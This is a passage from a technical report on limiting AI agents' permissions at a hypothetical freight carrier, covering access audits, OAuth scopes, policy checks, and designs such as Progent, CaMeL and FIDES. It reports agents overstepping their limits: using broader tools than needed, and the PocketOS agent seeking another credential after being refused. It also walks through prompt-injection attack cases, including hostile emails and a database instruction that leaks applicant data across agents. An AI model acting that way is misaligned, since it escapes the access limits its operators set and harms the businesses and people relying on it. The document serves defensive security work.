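The problem is much bigger by this count. Without guidance, Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of tasks on the original measure, but it used a broader tool at some point in 87.3%. For most models, labels alone mainly delayed use of the broader tool. Labels and the instruction together worked better, but three of the five models still used a broader tool in at least 39% of tasks.

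Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the broader tools partly by abandoning tasks. Without guidance, it completed only 19.9% of them, because it usually tried each narrower tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A carrier would probably prefer an agent that stops to one that rewrites its database, provided an employee reads the reports.

The results depend on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 55.9% for a small Llama model, whereas Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9%. Neither study used real freight software or the newest models of late 2026, so the percentages don't predict how often a current agent would misuse its access. Still, labels and an instruction take almost no effort to add, and they are worth adding as long as outsiders can't edit the labels. Removing the database tool is more reliable, because the agent then can't use it at all.

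### Harmless permissions that combine

Suppose the hypothetical carrier runs one agent that updates outside carriers' contact and bank details, and another that pays freight bills. Neither can do the other's job. But if the second agent pays whichever account is on file, a thief who gets the first to replace a carrier's bank details with their own will receive that carrier's next payment.

Companies have long had one employee add suppliers and another pay them, so that a fraud must either involve both employees or get past one who might ask questions. Dividing the work between two agents provides little of this protection if the paying agent accepts the other's record without an independent check.

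Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that reviewing permissions one at a time misses these combinations, and proposes a way to find them. The company first arranges its records as a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and so on. The distance between two records is 2^−(2D+1), where D is the level of the smallest unit that contains both. It is 1/2 if they share only the company (D = 0), 1/8 if they share a division (D = 1) and 1/32 if they share a department (D = 2). The company then multiplies the distance by a number from 1 to 2, depending on how sensitive the records are.

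One agent may influence another if it can write to a record the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. For a shared record, Parisel uses the greatest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read. If this distance reaches a threshold chosen by the company, Parisel treats the first agent as if it also had the second's permissions, along with those of any agent the second can influence, and so on along the chain.

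At the hypothetical carrier, the first agent writes carrier details, which belong to operations. The second reads those details and unpaid bills, which belong to finance. If the two divisions share no grouping smaller than the whole company, the distance between them is at least 1/2, well above the threshold of about 0.22 in Parisel's example of finance and engineering. The first agent therefore counts as able to make payments. If the carrier requires editing carrier details and making payments to be kept separate, the analysis flags the pair of agents. It would also flag an agent that can influence whoever approves its requests.

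Parisel applied the method only to an invented company, so nobody knows how many false alarms it would produce in a real one. The method by design counts influence that might never occur. It also leaves out physical safety and financial loss, two of a carrier's main concerns, and gives a distance of zero to reading a record and deleting it.

A carrier with a few agents can skip the arithmetic and list, for each important record, which people and systems can change it and which act on it without checking it. The list should include ordinary software, such as the route planner that relies on maintenance records.

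### Auditing the agent's access

The company can find most excess access by comparing what it has granted with what the agent has used:

1. List every permission the agent has, working from the records of each connected system and not from the agent's own settings. Include tokens that vendors hold. Search the files, emails and notes the agent can read for passwords and keys, then cancel any that turn up.
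2. Choose a period, such as 90 days, and count how often the agent used each permission. For a general tool, count each kind of change separately. If several programs share the account, give the agent its own account first, or the count will include their work.
3. Remove the permissions the agent didn't use. For each broad permission it did use, find out whether a narrower one would have been enough.
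4. Look for dangerous pairs among the permissions that remain, including those of other agents and programs.
5. Repeat the audit regularly, and whenever a tool, an agent or a procedure changes.

Step 3 requires judgment because an agent may use access it doesn't need. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents used administrator tools for tasks that ordinary tools could do. A company that kept all the access its agent had used would keep the administrator tools too.

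Suppose the hypothetical carrier had connected its agent through an operations manager's account. At the agent's usual daily rates, a 90-day audit might produce these invented results:

| Permission | Use in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Look up shipments, trucks and carriers | Every day | Keep |
| Book a carrier | 1,800 bookings | Keep |
| Order parts | 1,350 orders | Keep |
| Change a route or delivery address | 3,600 changes, 90 of them to addresses | Keep routes, remove addresses |
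| Edit any maintenance entry | 5,400 edits, 270 of which closed a defect | Keep corrections, remove closing defects |
| Edit carriers' contact and bank details | 14 edits, all to phone numbers | Remove |
| Run any database command | 13 times, all for one weekly report | Replace with a read-only report |
| Pay freight bills | Never | Remove |
| Create user accounts | Never | Remove |

Only the last two permissions went unused, so removing what the agent hadn't used would have left most of the danger. Employees would take over about one address change and three defect closures a day, which is manageable. The carrier could later let the agent change addresses again, with an approval gate. The remaining permissions still need rules, such as a maximum price for a booking.

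The carrier then looks for pairs of permissions that are dangerous together. An agent that can both book carriers and edit their contact details could send a booking confirmation to a thief, which is another reason to remove its permission to edit contact details. An agent that orders parts shouldn't also be able to record their arrival, because it could then trigger payment for parts that never came.

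### What past use doesn't reveal

An audit that covers September to November won't show what the agent needs during a January snowstorm. If an action is needed once a year, on a random day, a 90-day audit has a 75% chance of missing it. Rarely needed actions may also be the most urgent, such as sending a load of medicines to the nearest cold store when a trailer's refrigeration fails. Before the carrier removes any access, dispatchers and mechanics should review the list and look back through at least a year of unusual events.

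The agent doesn't need permanent access for these cases. An employee could make the change, or give the agent a temporary credential that covers only that load and expires within hours. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. Someone has to be available to issue them overnight, or the carrier will be tempted to make the access permanent.

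Past use can also include misuse. If a thief had already tricked the agent into changing two addresses, those changes would be counted as normal work. The carrier should check a sample of the riskiest calls against the customer's order before treating them as evidence that the agent needs the access.

Removing access can cause trouble at first because the agent will run into new errors. The PocketOS agent went looking for another credential after such an error. The carrier should therefore remove stray passwords and general tools before it restricts narrower tools. For the first few weeks, an employee should review every refused call to see whether the agent needed that access and what it tried next.

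## Writing permissions for each tool, value and credential

After the audit, the hypothetical carrier's agent can still book carriers, order parts, change routes and correct maintenance entries. It needs all four permissions for its work, but each one also allows harmful calls. An agent allowed to book any carrier at any price could book a thief at twice the market rate. The carrier therefore has to decide which bookings, orders, routes and entries to accept, then find software that can enforce those decisions.

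### Five levels of scope

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access. The freight examples in the table are this report's own.

| Level | What the company limits | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools the model can see | An agent that only answers "where is my shipment?" has no booking tool |
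| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The booking tool appears only when a load has a price but no carrier |
| Argument | Which values a call may carry | The tool accepts only load 4471, a verified carrier and a rate up to $1,900 |
| Data | How much information comes back | A request for dock hours returns the hours, without the customer's contacts, bank details or notes |
| Delegation | What a sub-agent inherits | An agent that checks port fees for a quote can read the terminals' websites but can't send the quote |

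Hiding a tool works better than telling the agent not to use it, because the program can reject any call to a hidden tool. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, built a system that reveals a high-risk tool only when the task needs it next and trusted evidence shows that someone has authorised it. For example, the system hides the email-sending tool until a separate step has confirmed the recipient. In a controlled benchmark, it stopped all injected calls to hidden high-risk tools, and agents still completed the tasks that required authorisation. Tests with seven hosted models showed the same pattern.

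The protection failed when hostile text could forge the evidence it relied on. If a carrier hides the "change destination" tool from the agent until the warehouse confirms a new dock, that confirmation must come from the warehouse's booking system, not from the agent's summary of an email.

Hiding some tools from an agent doesn't limit what it does with the others. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common software for building agents and found controls over which tools an agent could use, but no default check on whether each call was authorised. If a company switches on "book carrier" in such software, the agent can book any carrier at any price until the company adds its own check.

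Limits on a sub-agent (one that another agent starts for part of a job) should come from the original task. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that limits the agent's authority for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text. The main agent can pass part of that authority to a sub-agent but can't add to it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions, and that any unapproved delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.

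### An identity for each agent and a token for each task

The same agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, keeping a register of agents and refusing access to any that isn't on it. If the hypothetical carrier split its agent in two, one for bookings and one for maintenance records, each would need its own account. A thief who stole the booking agent's key couldn't use it to edit maintenance records.

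When a planner gives the agent a task, the agent should act on the planner's behalf. The token names both of them, and the software allows a call only if the planner and the agent each have permission to make it. A planner who can't pay freight bills therefore can't get the agent to pay one.

But when a carrier's email triggers the agent at 3 a.m., no planner has asked for anything. The agent has to act as itself, so its own permissions are the only limit, and they should be narrower than the ones it has during a planner's task. It shouldn't use the account of whichever planner logged in last, because the log would then name the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

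A token for one task might name the agent, the planner, load 4471 and the booking tool, and expire after ten minutes. The agent must prove its identity to get this token, but using a permanent master key to do so would defeat the purpose of limiting the token. Surapani and colleagues use two credentials instead. The company's computing platform gives the program that runs the agent a proof of identity, which only lets the program request a token. A separate program, the issuer, checks the request against the rules and issues a token for the task.

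Short lifetimes matter because a permission can stay open after the work is done. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and keeping access to a minimum while the permission lasts. Suppose each of the carrier's 20 daily bookings came with a one-hour token. If the tokens didn't overlap, the agent could make bookings for 20 hours a day, even though each booking might take a minute. Five-minute tokens would reduce this to 100 minutes. Tying each token to one load helps even more, because a hijacked agent could then misuse it only for that load.

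The program that makes the tool calls should attach the token, so the token never enters the model's input. Otherwise, an attacker could send a message telling the model to copy the token into a reply. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. The issuer should also cancel a token when the task ends early or when someone changes the agent's model or instructions.

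### What OAuth scopes leave out

Many online services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use another without receiving the user's password. When a company connects an agent to its shipment-tracking service, an employee logs in and approves a list of permissions, and the service issues a token limited to those permissions. These permissions are called scopes, and each is usually a short label, such as "shipments.write".

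The scopes on an OAuth token can separate reading from writing, or shipments from invoices. The token can also have an expiry time and name the service that should accept it. But a scope such as "shipments.write" doesn't specify a load, a maximum rate, a recipient or the task that justifies the change. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program include these details when it asks for permission, for example to book load 4471 for up to $1,900. This helps only if the transport management system enforces them.

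Even choosing among existing scopes can be difficult. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) mapped the scopes of ten popular applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions were available through more than one route in the scope hierarchy. In Outlook, scope names could mislead, because "Mail.ReadWrite" didn't cover everything "Mail.Read" did.

Zhu and colleagues also found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave it access to 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete emails, although it only provided features for reading them. The vendors may have fixed these connectors since 2025. The problem also occurs outside AI. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites research in which 18.5%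 of OAuth deployments on the web requested unnecessary scopes.

Before approving a connector, the carrier should list the functions that each scope allows and choose the narrowest scope that covers the work. There may be no single narrowest scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in real scope catalogues. For example, one scope might cover shipments and invoices, while another covers shipments and customer contacts. An agent that needs only shipments could use either, so the carrier would have to decide whether it would rather expose invoices or customer contacts.

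### Adding limits to an old transport management system

An old transport management system may offer only "read" and "write". The company can still set finer limits by putting a gateway, a separate program that receives every call, between the agent and the old system:

1. Give the gateway its own account in the transport management system, and store the password where the agent can't read it.
2. Set the system to accept that account only from the gateway's network address, and close the agent's old account.
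3. Replace "write" with a few specific tools, such as "book carrier" and "change route".
4. For each call, have the gateway check the task token, look up the current record and compare the requested values with the rules.
5. If the call passes, have the gateway make the change with its own account, read the record back, and return only the fields the agent needs.

The second step is the easiest to skip, but if the agent can still reach the old system directly, the gateway limits only the calls that go through it.

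Reading the record back catches side effects. For instance, the old system might automatically offer a load to other carriers whenever someone changes the pickup time. The agent's call would look harmless, and only the updated record would show the offer.

A gateway also has less context than the agent's own program. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in which checks close to the model have the most information about the task, while checks close to the records are the hardest to bypass. The carrier can give the gateway some of that information by having the issuer put the load number and the planner's name in the token. The carrier must also protect the gateway well, because the gateway's account can change every shipment.

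### Checking calls with Progent

A policy check applies the same rule every time, whereas a model enforcing these limits itself would sometimes fail. Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them because, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, the access an agent needs depends on its task. An agent confirming the dock appointment for load 4471 needs permission to change that one appointment, but it doesn't need permission to change anything when summarising the load's history.

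Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a policy check that sits between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, under conditions on the values in the call. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a pattern of text. A freight rule in this style might look like this:

```
allow book_carrier
  when load = 4471
   and carrier is one of [C-102, C-318, C-440]
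   and rate <= 1900
```

Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. It can then stop the agent or ask a person what to do, but by default it returns a message explaining the refusal, and the agent tries something else. The conditions cover only the values in the call, so they can't be used to check whether a carrier's insurance has lapsed. The carrier would need to put that check in the gateway or keep the list of carrier numbers up to date.

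Employees can write general rules that apply to every task. A model writes the rules for a particular task, using the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text. The general rules take priority, so if one explicitly allows a call, Progent doesn't check the task's rules. For example, a general rule allowing every booking under $1,900 would override a task rule that limits the agent to load 4471. It is therefore safer to use general rules to forbid calls and task rules to allow them.

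As the agent works, the model may propose new rules based on what it has read. Progent uses a solver to check whether any call would pass the new rules but not the old ones. If no call would, the change only narrows the agent's access, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change counts as widening and waits for approval.

For example, a planner might ask the agent to reroute the next day's late deliveries. Once the agent finds three late loads, the model can limit the reroute tool to those three without anyone's approval. If an email then causes the model to add the "change destination" tool, the solver detects the new access and Progent holds the change. Only 6% of the rule changes in Shi and colleagues' experiment added access.

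Tests of the effect used two sets of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, neither of which covers freight. The percentages are attack success rates across the tested scenarios.

| Test and agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

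The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, with a slight drop for some models. All three models are now old, but the check should remain useful with newer ones because it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

Most of the benefit came from the rules that the model wrote at the start, which alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. The 1.0% in the table comes from a setting in which Progent automatically approved every widening, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every widening, no attack succeeded. However, Shi and colleagues assumed that this reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious address, which a busy dispatcher might not do.

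Progent's approach also assumes that the user's first request is honest. That is reasonable when a planner types it, but much of the carrier's work starts with an outsider's email. If the model wrote its rules from that email, the outsider would influence the agent's permissions as well as its task. For such work, employees should write a fixed set of permissions for each type of email. A message about a dock appointment, for example, would let the agent change the appointment time for one existing load and nothing else.

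### MiniScope and elastic least privilege

MiniScope limits agents by whole OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers all of them while opening the fewest functions in total. If the agent lacks one of those scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the current session or always, or to refuse it. The agent never receives the real credentials, because MiniScope adds them after checking each call.

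In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete the email. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the user sees an unexpected request for full access to the mailbox. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

For freight, MiniScope's main weakness is that it doesn't restrict values within a scope. Once a dispatcher allowed "shipments.write", the agent could send a truck to any address. MiniScope also needs someone to respond to its permission prompts, and often nobody is available at 3 a.m. Its solver would be more useful to the carrier during set-up, for finding connectors that request more permissions than they need.

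Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose charging an agent for the extra access it holds. The agent has a small amount of access free of charge and can borrow more, for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Its budget refills steadily, and the cost per minute is:

*cost* = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

Here, *w* is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The surcharge *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* equals 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* measures how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. One forbidden combination is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send or change something. Once an agent has had access to one of these, *φ* = 1/3 and *s* = 1.5. After two, *φ* = 2/3 and *s* = 3. The system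 always refuses access to the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower *s*, because what the agent has read stays in the model's input.

Suppose the carrier's agent has read an outside email and wants to change a route. Write access would use 3 × 3 = 9 units a minute without a surcharge, or 180 units if the agent kept it for the maximum of 20 minutes and 18 if it returned it after two. If the agent then needed a confidential customer record, the system would refuse because it forbids combining outside content, write access and confidential data. Freight agents often need all three, so the carrier would have to divide the work between separate sessions or allow exceptions.

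The budget limits how much extra access an agent can hold over time, even if the prices don't affect the model's behavior. It doesn't limit the harm from a single call, since changing an address takes only a moment. A hijacked agent could also use up the whole budget and delay legitimate work.

The proposal's example is a simulation with invented settings, so it doesn't measure any real effect on attacks or completed tasks. Parkinson and colleagues' privilege-label experiment from the same month supports one part of the proposal, because irrelevant labels in the same format didn't have the same effect. In the best case, combining privilege labels with an instruction raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nobody has yet shown that prices or a budget would improve on this result.

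Progent's design fits the carrier best of the three, because the danger in freight usually comes from a value such as an address, a rate or a supplier. The carrier can also borrow temporary access from the elastic proposal without adopting its prices.

### The hypothetical carrier's rules

Each of the carrier's general rules below describes calls to refuse. A call that passes all of them must also match a permission for the current task.

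```
BOOK A CARRIER (load, carrier, rate)
  refuse unless the load has no carrier yet
    and the carrier is on the verified list
    and its contact details have not changed for 30 days
    and the rate is within the limit for that load

ORDER A PART (part, supplier, quantity)
  refuse unless the part is on the parts list
    and the supplier is listed for that part
    and the quantity is within the limit for that part
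  take the price and bank account from the supplier file

REROUTE A TRUCK (truck, load, route)
  refuse unless the truck belongs to the company
    and the final consignee and address stay the same
    and the route adds no stop where goods leave the truck
    and the road allows this truck and its cargo

ADD TO A MAINTENANCE RECORD (truck, entry)
  refuse unless the entry is a note or a correction
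    and a correction changes only a part's name or number
    and the corrected entry has no open safety defect
  keep the original entry

ANY OTHER CHANGE
  refuse

TASK 7031 (opened by a planner, ends after 10 minutes)
  allow BOOK A CARRIER for load 4471
```

Employees maintain the lists and limits, and the agent has no tool for editing them. An employee adds a carrier to the verified list only after checking its safety record and confirming its identity by calling a number from an independent source. The 30-day condition exists because cargo thieves change the contact details of the carriers they impersonate.

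The consignee is the company or person that receives the goods. The reroute rule compares the address as well as the name, since a thief would probably keep the customer's name and change only the address. It also forbids new unloading stops, because a thief could otherwise leave the final address unchanged and have the driver drop off the goods on the way.

The agent can correct maintenance records only by adding new entries, so it can't erase existing ones. It also can't change the vehicle identifier on an entry, because moving a brake defect to another truck's record would make the first truck look safe.

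Running one honest call and one hostile call through each rule gives the following results. Each honest call also has a matching task permission.

| Rule | Honest call | Hostile call |
|---|---|---|
| Book a carrier | Book verified carrier C-318 for load 4471 at $1,850, with a limit of $1,900. **Allowed.** | An email asks the agent to book a "partner company" for the load at $1,850. **Refused:** the company isn't on the list. |
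| Order a part | Order 8 brake pads from their listed supplier, with a limit of 12. **Allowed.** | Text in an online catalogue persuades the agent to order 400 from an unknown seller. **Refused:** the supplier and quantity both fail. |
| Reroute a truck | Send truck 88 around a closed road to the same warehouse. **Allowed.** | An email reports a fault at the warehouse and gives another address. **Refused:** the final address has changed. |
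| Add to a maintenance record | Add a note that a mechanic replaced a wiper blade. **Allowed.** | A message from a driver's stolen phone asks the agent to mark a brake defect as repaired. **Refused:** the agent can't change a defect's status. |

These refusals depend on accurate records, so if an employee adds a thief to the verified list, the first hostile call can succeed.

### Calls that pass, and honest work that doesn't

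A harmful call can satisfy every rule. In the thefts the FBI describes, criminals sometimes take over a genuine carrier's computer. If that carrier is on the verified list, the thieves can use its real email account to accept load 4471 at $1,850, without changing its contact details. The rules then allow the booking, and the thieves collect the goods.

A hijacked agent could also order 12 brake pads every day, or always choose the same verified carrier even when others are cheaper. A daily spending cap would limit the orders, but the choice of carrier is hard to tell from an ordinary business decision. Shi and colleagues reported their AgentDojo results without two similar attacks, which steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because they reasoned that a person couldn't detect the manipulation either.

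Free text is another gap, because the rules stop the agent from closing a brake defect but not from adding a note that says "brakes repaired". A mechanic in a hurry might read the note and close the defect. The software should label every entry the agent writes and show mechanics where the information came from.

Rules drafted by a model need checking too. Zhu and colleagues gave models a plan and a complete list of scopes and asked them to choose the least access that would work. Three leading models of 2025 chose correctly in 70–83% of cases, and two open models in 20–34%. When the leading models made mistakes, they mostly granted too much access, which is hard to notice because the agent still works. Newer models may do better, but a freight rule can still contain a simple mistake, such as comparing a rate in euros with a limit in dollars.

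People make such mistakes too. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that writing Progent's rules by hand is error-prone and warns that hostile text could lead the model to loosen them later. Progent's solver can detect the loosening, but not a mistake in the original rule. A model can save time by drafting the rules, provided an employee then tests each rule with several calls it should block.

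Tight rules also block legitimate work. For example, a new carrier may have the only refrigerated truck available on a holiday weekend, or a customer may have a good reason to change an address. Iyer and Babu propose measuring this with an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never sees a tool it legitimately needs. Shi and colleagues instead report completed tasks. That measure can miss false denials, because an agent that Progent wrongly blocks may finish the task another way. Their comparison does suggest that checking values blocks less legitimate work than removing whole tools, since agents completed fewer tasks under a defence that removed tools without checking values than under Progent. That defence also let more attacks through.

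These studies give no false-denial rate for freight, but the hypothetical carrier can estimate its own before enforcing the rules. It can run them on the 12,150 bookings, orders, reroutes and maintenance edits its agent made during the 90-day audit and count the refusals. It should expect at least 360, or four a day, because it has returned 90 address changes and 270 defect closures to employees. Any other refusal is either a false denial or a correct block of a bad call that nobody had noticed.

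The refusal message should say only that the rate needs a dispatcher's decision. If it says that $1,950 exceeds the $1,900 limit, the agent may repeat the limit to the carrier it is negotiating with, and the carrier's next offer will be exactly $1,900.

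## Keeping untrusted text away from decisions to act

A hijacked agent can do harm without breaking any rules. Suppose the hypothetical carrier sets each load's price limit $100 above the usual rate. If hostile text caused the agent to pay the maximum every time, 20 bookings a day would cost an extra $2,000, and the policy check would allow all of them.

Besides limiting what the agent may do, the carrier can stop outside text from influencing which action it takes. This is difficult because agents are supposed to follow some of the instructions they find. For example, Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be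 unable to trigger a harmful action. To achieve this, each design limits the kinds of work the agent can do.

### Choosing the action before reading

In the simplest design, the action selector, the model only matches a request to an action on a fixed list. When a customer asks about a late load, the model picks "send tracking link" and ordinary code sends it. The model never receives the results of an action, so hostile text in a shipment record can't reach it. A dishonest customer can at most trigger the wrong action, which is harmless if every action on the list is safe for that customer to use. This design can answer tracking questions, but it can't rebook a dock appointment, because the model would need to read the free slots before choosing one.

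Plan-then-execute lets an agent take several steps. When the agent is asked to confirm the next day's dock appointments, the model lists its tool calls before reading any email: fetch the appointments, read each warehouse's reply and record the confirmed times. The program refuses any call that isn't on the list, so the thief's email in the diverted-load example couldn't have added a call to "change destination". The email could still have supplied a false time, because the plan fixes which calls the agent makes but not the values in them. The agent also can't do work in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as responding to a driver's report of a breakdown.

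Context minimisation keeps outsiders' arguments from influencing the agent's reply. When a customer emails to ask for a quote, the model converts the email into a database query containing the origin, destination and weight. The program then deletes the email from the model's input before the model writes a reply, so the customer's reasons for deserving a discount can't affect the price. This also means the agent can't negotiate, because it can't respond to those reasons.

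### Giving the reading to a second model

Suppose 40 carriers email offers for the same load. In the map-reduce design, a separate copy of the model reads each email and may return only a number, and ordinary code picks the lowest. A malicious sender could make the model return a false rate for their own offer, but they could have quoted a false rate anyway, and their email can't affect how the model reads the other 39 emails. The agent would miss an offer that can't be reduced to one number, such as two carriers proposing to split the journey.

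The programmer Simon Willison proposed a more general version in 2023, known as the dual-LLM design. A planning model receives trusted requests and chooses the tool calls, but is never given outside text. A separate reading model, which has no tools, processes that text. When the planning model needs a rate from an email, the reading model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a name such as RATE. The planning model can then pass RATE to the booking tool without being given the rate itself.

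*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes how this design fails when the outside text sets out the steps to take. For example, a customer might attach a routing guide with a different procedure for each warehouse. The planning model isn't allowed to read the guide, so an employee would have to turn it into a plan first.

The reading model can also leak information. If it drafts a reply to a carrier using the company's notes on the load, a hostile email could get it to include the maximum rate. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that a two-model agent can leak private notes in this way. It also proves that labeling the values with their sources, and checking those labels before anything is sent, prevents the leak in the plan it examined.

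### How CaMeL checks where a value came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds such records to the two-model design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. If a planner asked the agent to move load 4471 to the time the warehouse had offered, the program might look like this:

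```
email = read_latest_email(load = 4471, sender = "warehouse")
slot  = ask_reading_model("Which time is offered?", email)
change_appointment(load = 4471, time = slot)
```

The interpreter records each value's sources and who may read it. Here, the load number comes from the planner and the time comes from the email. A value calculated from others inherits their records. Before each tool call, a Python rule checks the values and their records, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

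CaMeL can accept an address that a planner typed and refuse the same address copied out of an email. An ordinary check on values would treat the two the same. CaMeL can also refuse to email a customer's contract rate to anyone not on that rate's list of readers.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that defences such as CaMeL reduce the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents complete by up to 30%. These defences also use more tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

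### Attacks and gaps found in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but freight companies often use several for one shipment. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attacked a group of three agents running GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another coordinated the work, and the third sent messages. The researchers hid an instruction in the database. The first two agents treated it as outside data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote a plan that included the attacker's extra email and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

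The researchers' remedy is multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels. In their tests with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark, and an attacker who knew how the agents exchanged messages could target the gap directly. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

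An attacker can corrupt a value that an agent uses even when the agent's plan is correct. In a scenario from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a homeowner asks a CaMeL agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent correctly plans to read the message and grant access, but an attacker has added a false instruction about the ID, so the agent gives the attacker access. A rule against taking IDs from messages would stop this attack, but it would also block the honest request, because the daughter's real ID is in the message too.

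The source records also have gaps. Suppose a plan assigns dock 4, then changes it to dock 7 if the email describes the load as urgent. If the email doesn't, the load stays at dock 4, and the record may not show that the email affected the choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that CaMeL can miss an influence in this way when the program doesn't take a branch. A carrier can avoid the problem by keeping conditions like this out of plans that lead to risky calls.

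CaMeL checks each call just before making it, so an agent might book a truck before finding that it can't move the dock appointment. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a certain step, and it gives the planning model an example of what would go wrong to help it repair the plan. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

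### FIDES and the cost of looking

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent decide during the task whether it needs to see outside text. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Once the model has read untrusted text, its later decisions also count as untrusted, and FIDES blocks any consequential call that results from them.

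To keep the agent useful, FIDES hides untrusted text behind names, as in the two-model design. The planning model can look at the text, but it can then no longer make certain calls. It can also ask the reading model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. A rule may accept such an answer because it is too short to contain an instruction.

Restricted answers would suit emails that reach the hypothetical carrier at night, when no planner has made a request. The reading model could classify each email as a rate offer, delay report, appointment change or something else, and the program could run a plan that employees had written for that type. A hostile email could still cause the program to run the wrong plan, but it couldn't add a new one.

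Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the rules on tool calls turned off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also resisted every attack once it had the same rules, so the main benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under them. The table shows the share of tasks completed without attacks.

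| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Banking tasks are probably the closest to freight work, because many involve reading a document and doing what it says. FIDES deliberately blocks most of those tasks. A better model helps with other failures, such as confusing the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

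No attack succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they knew in advance where the hostile text would be. A carrier has to find those fields itself, and mislabeling one as trusted would let an attack through.

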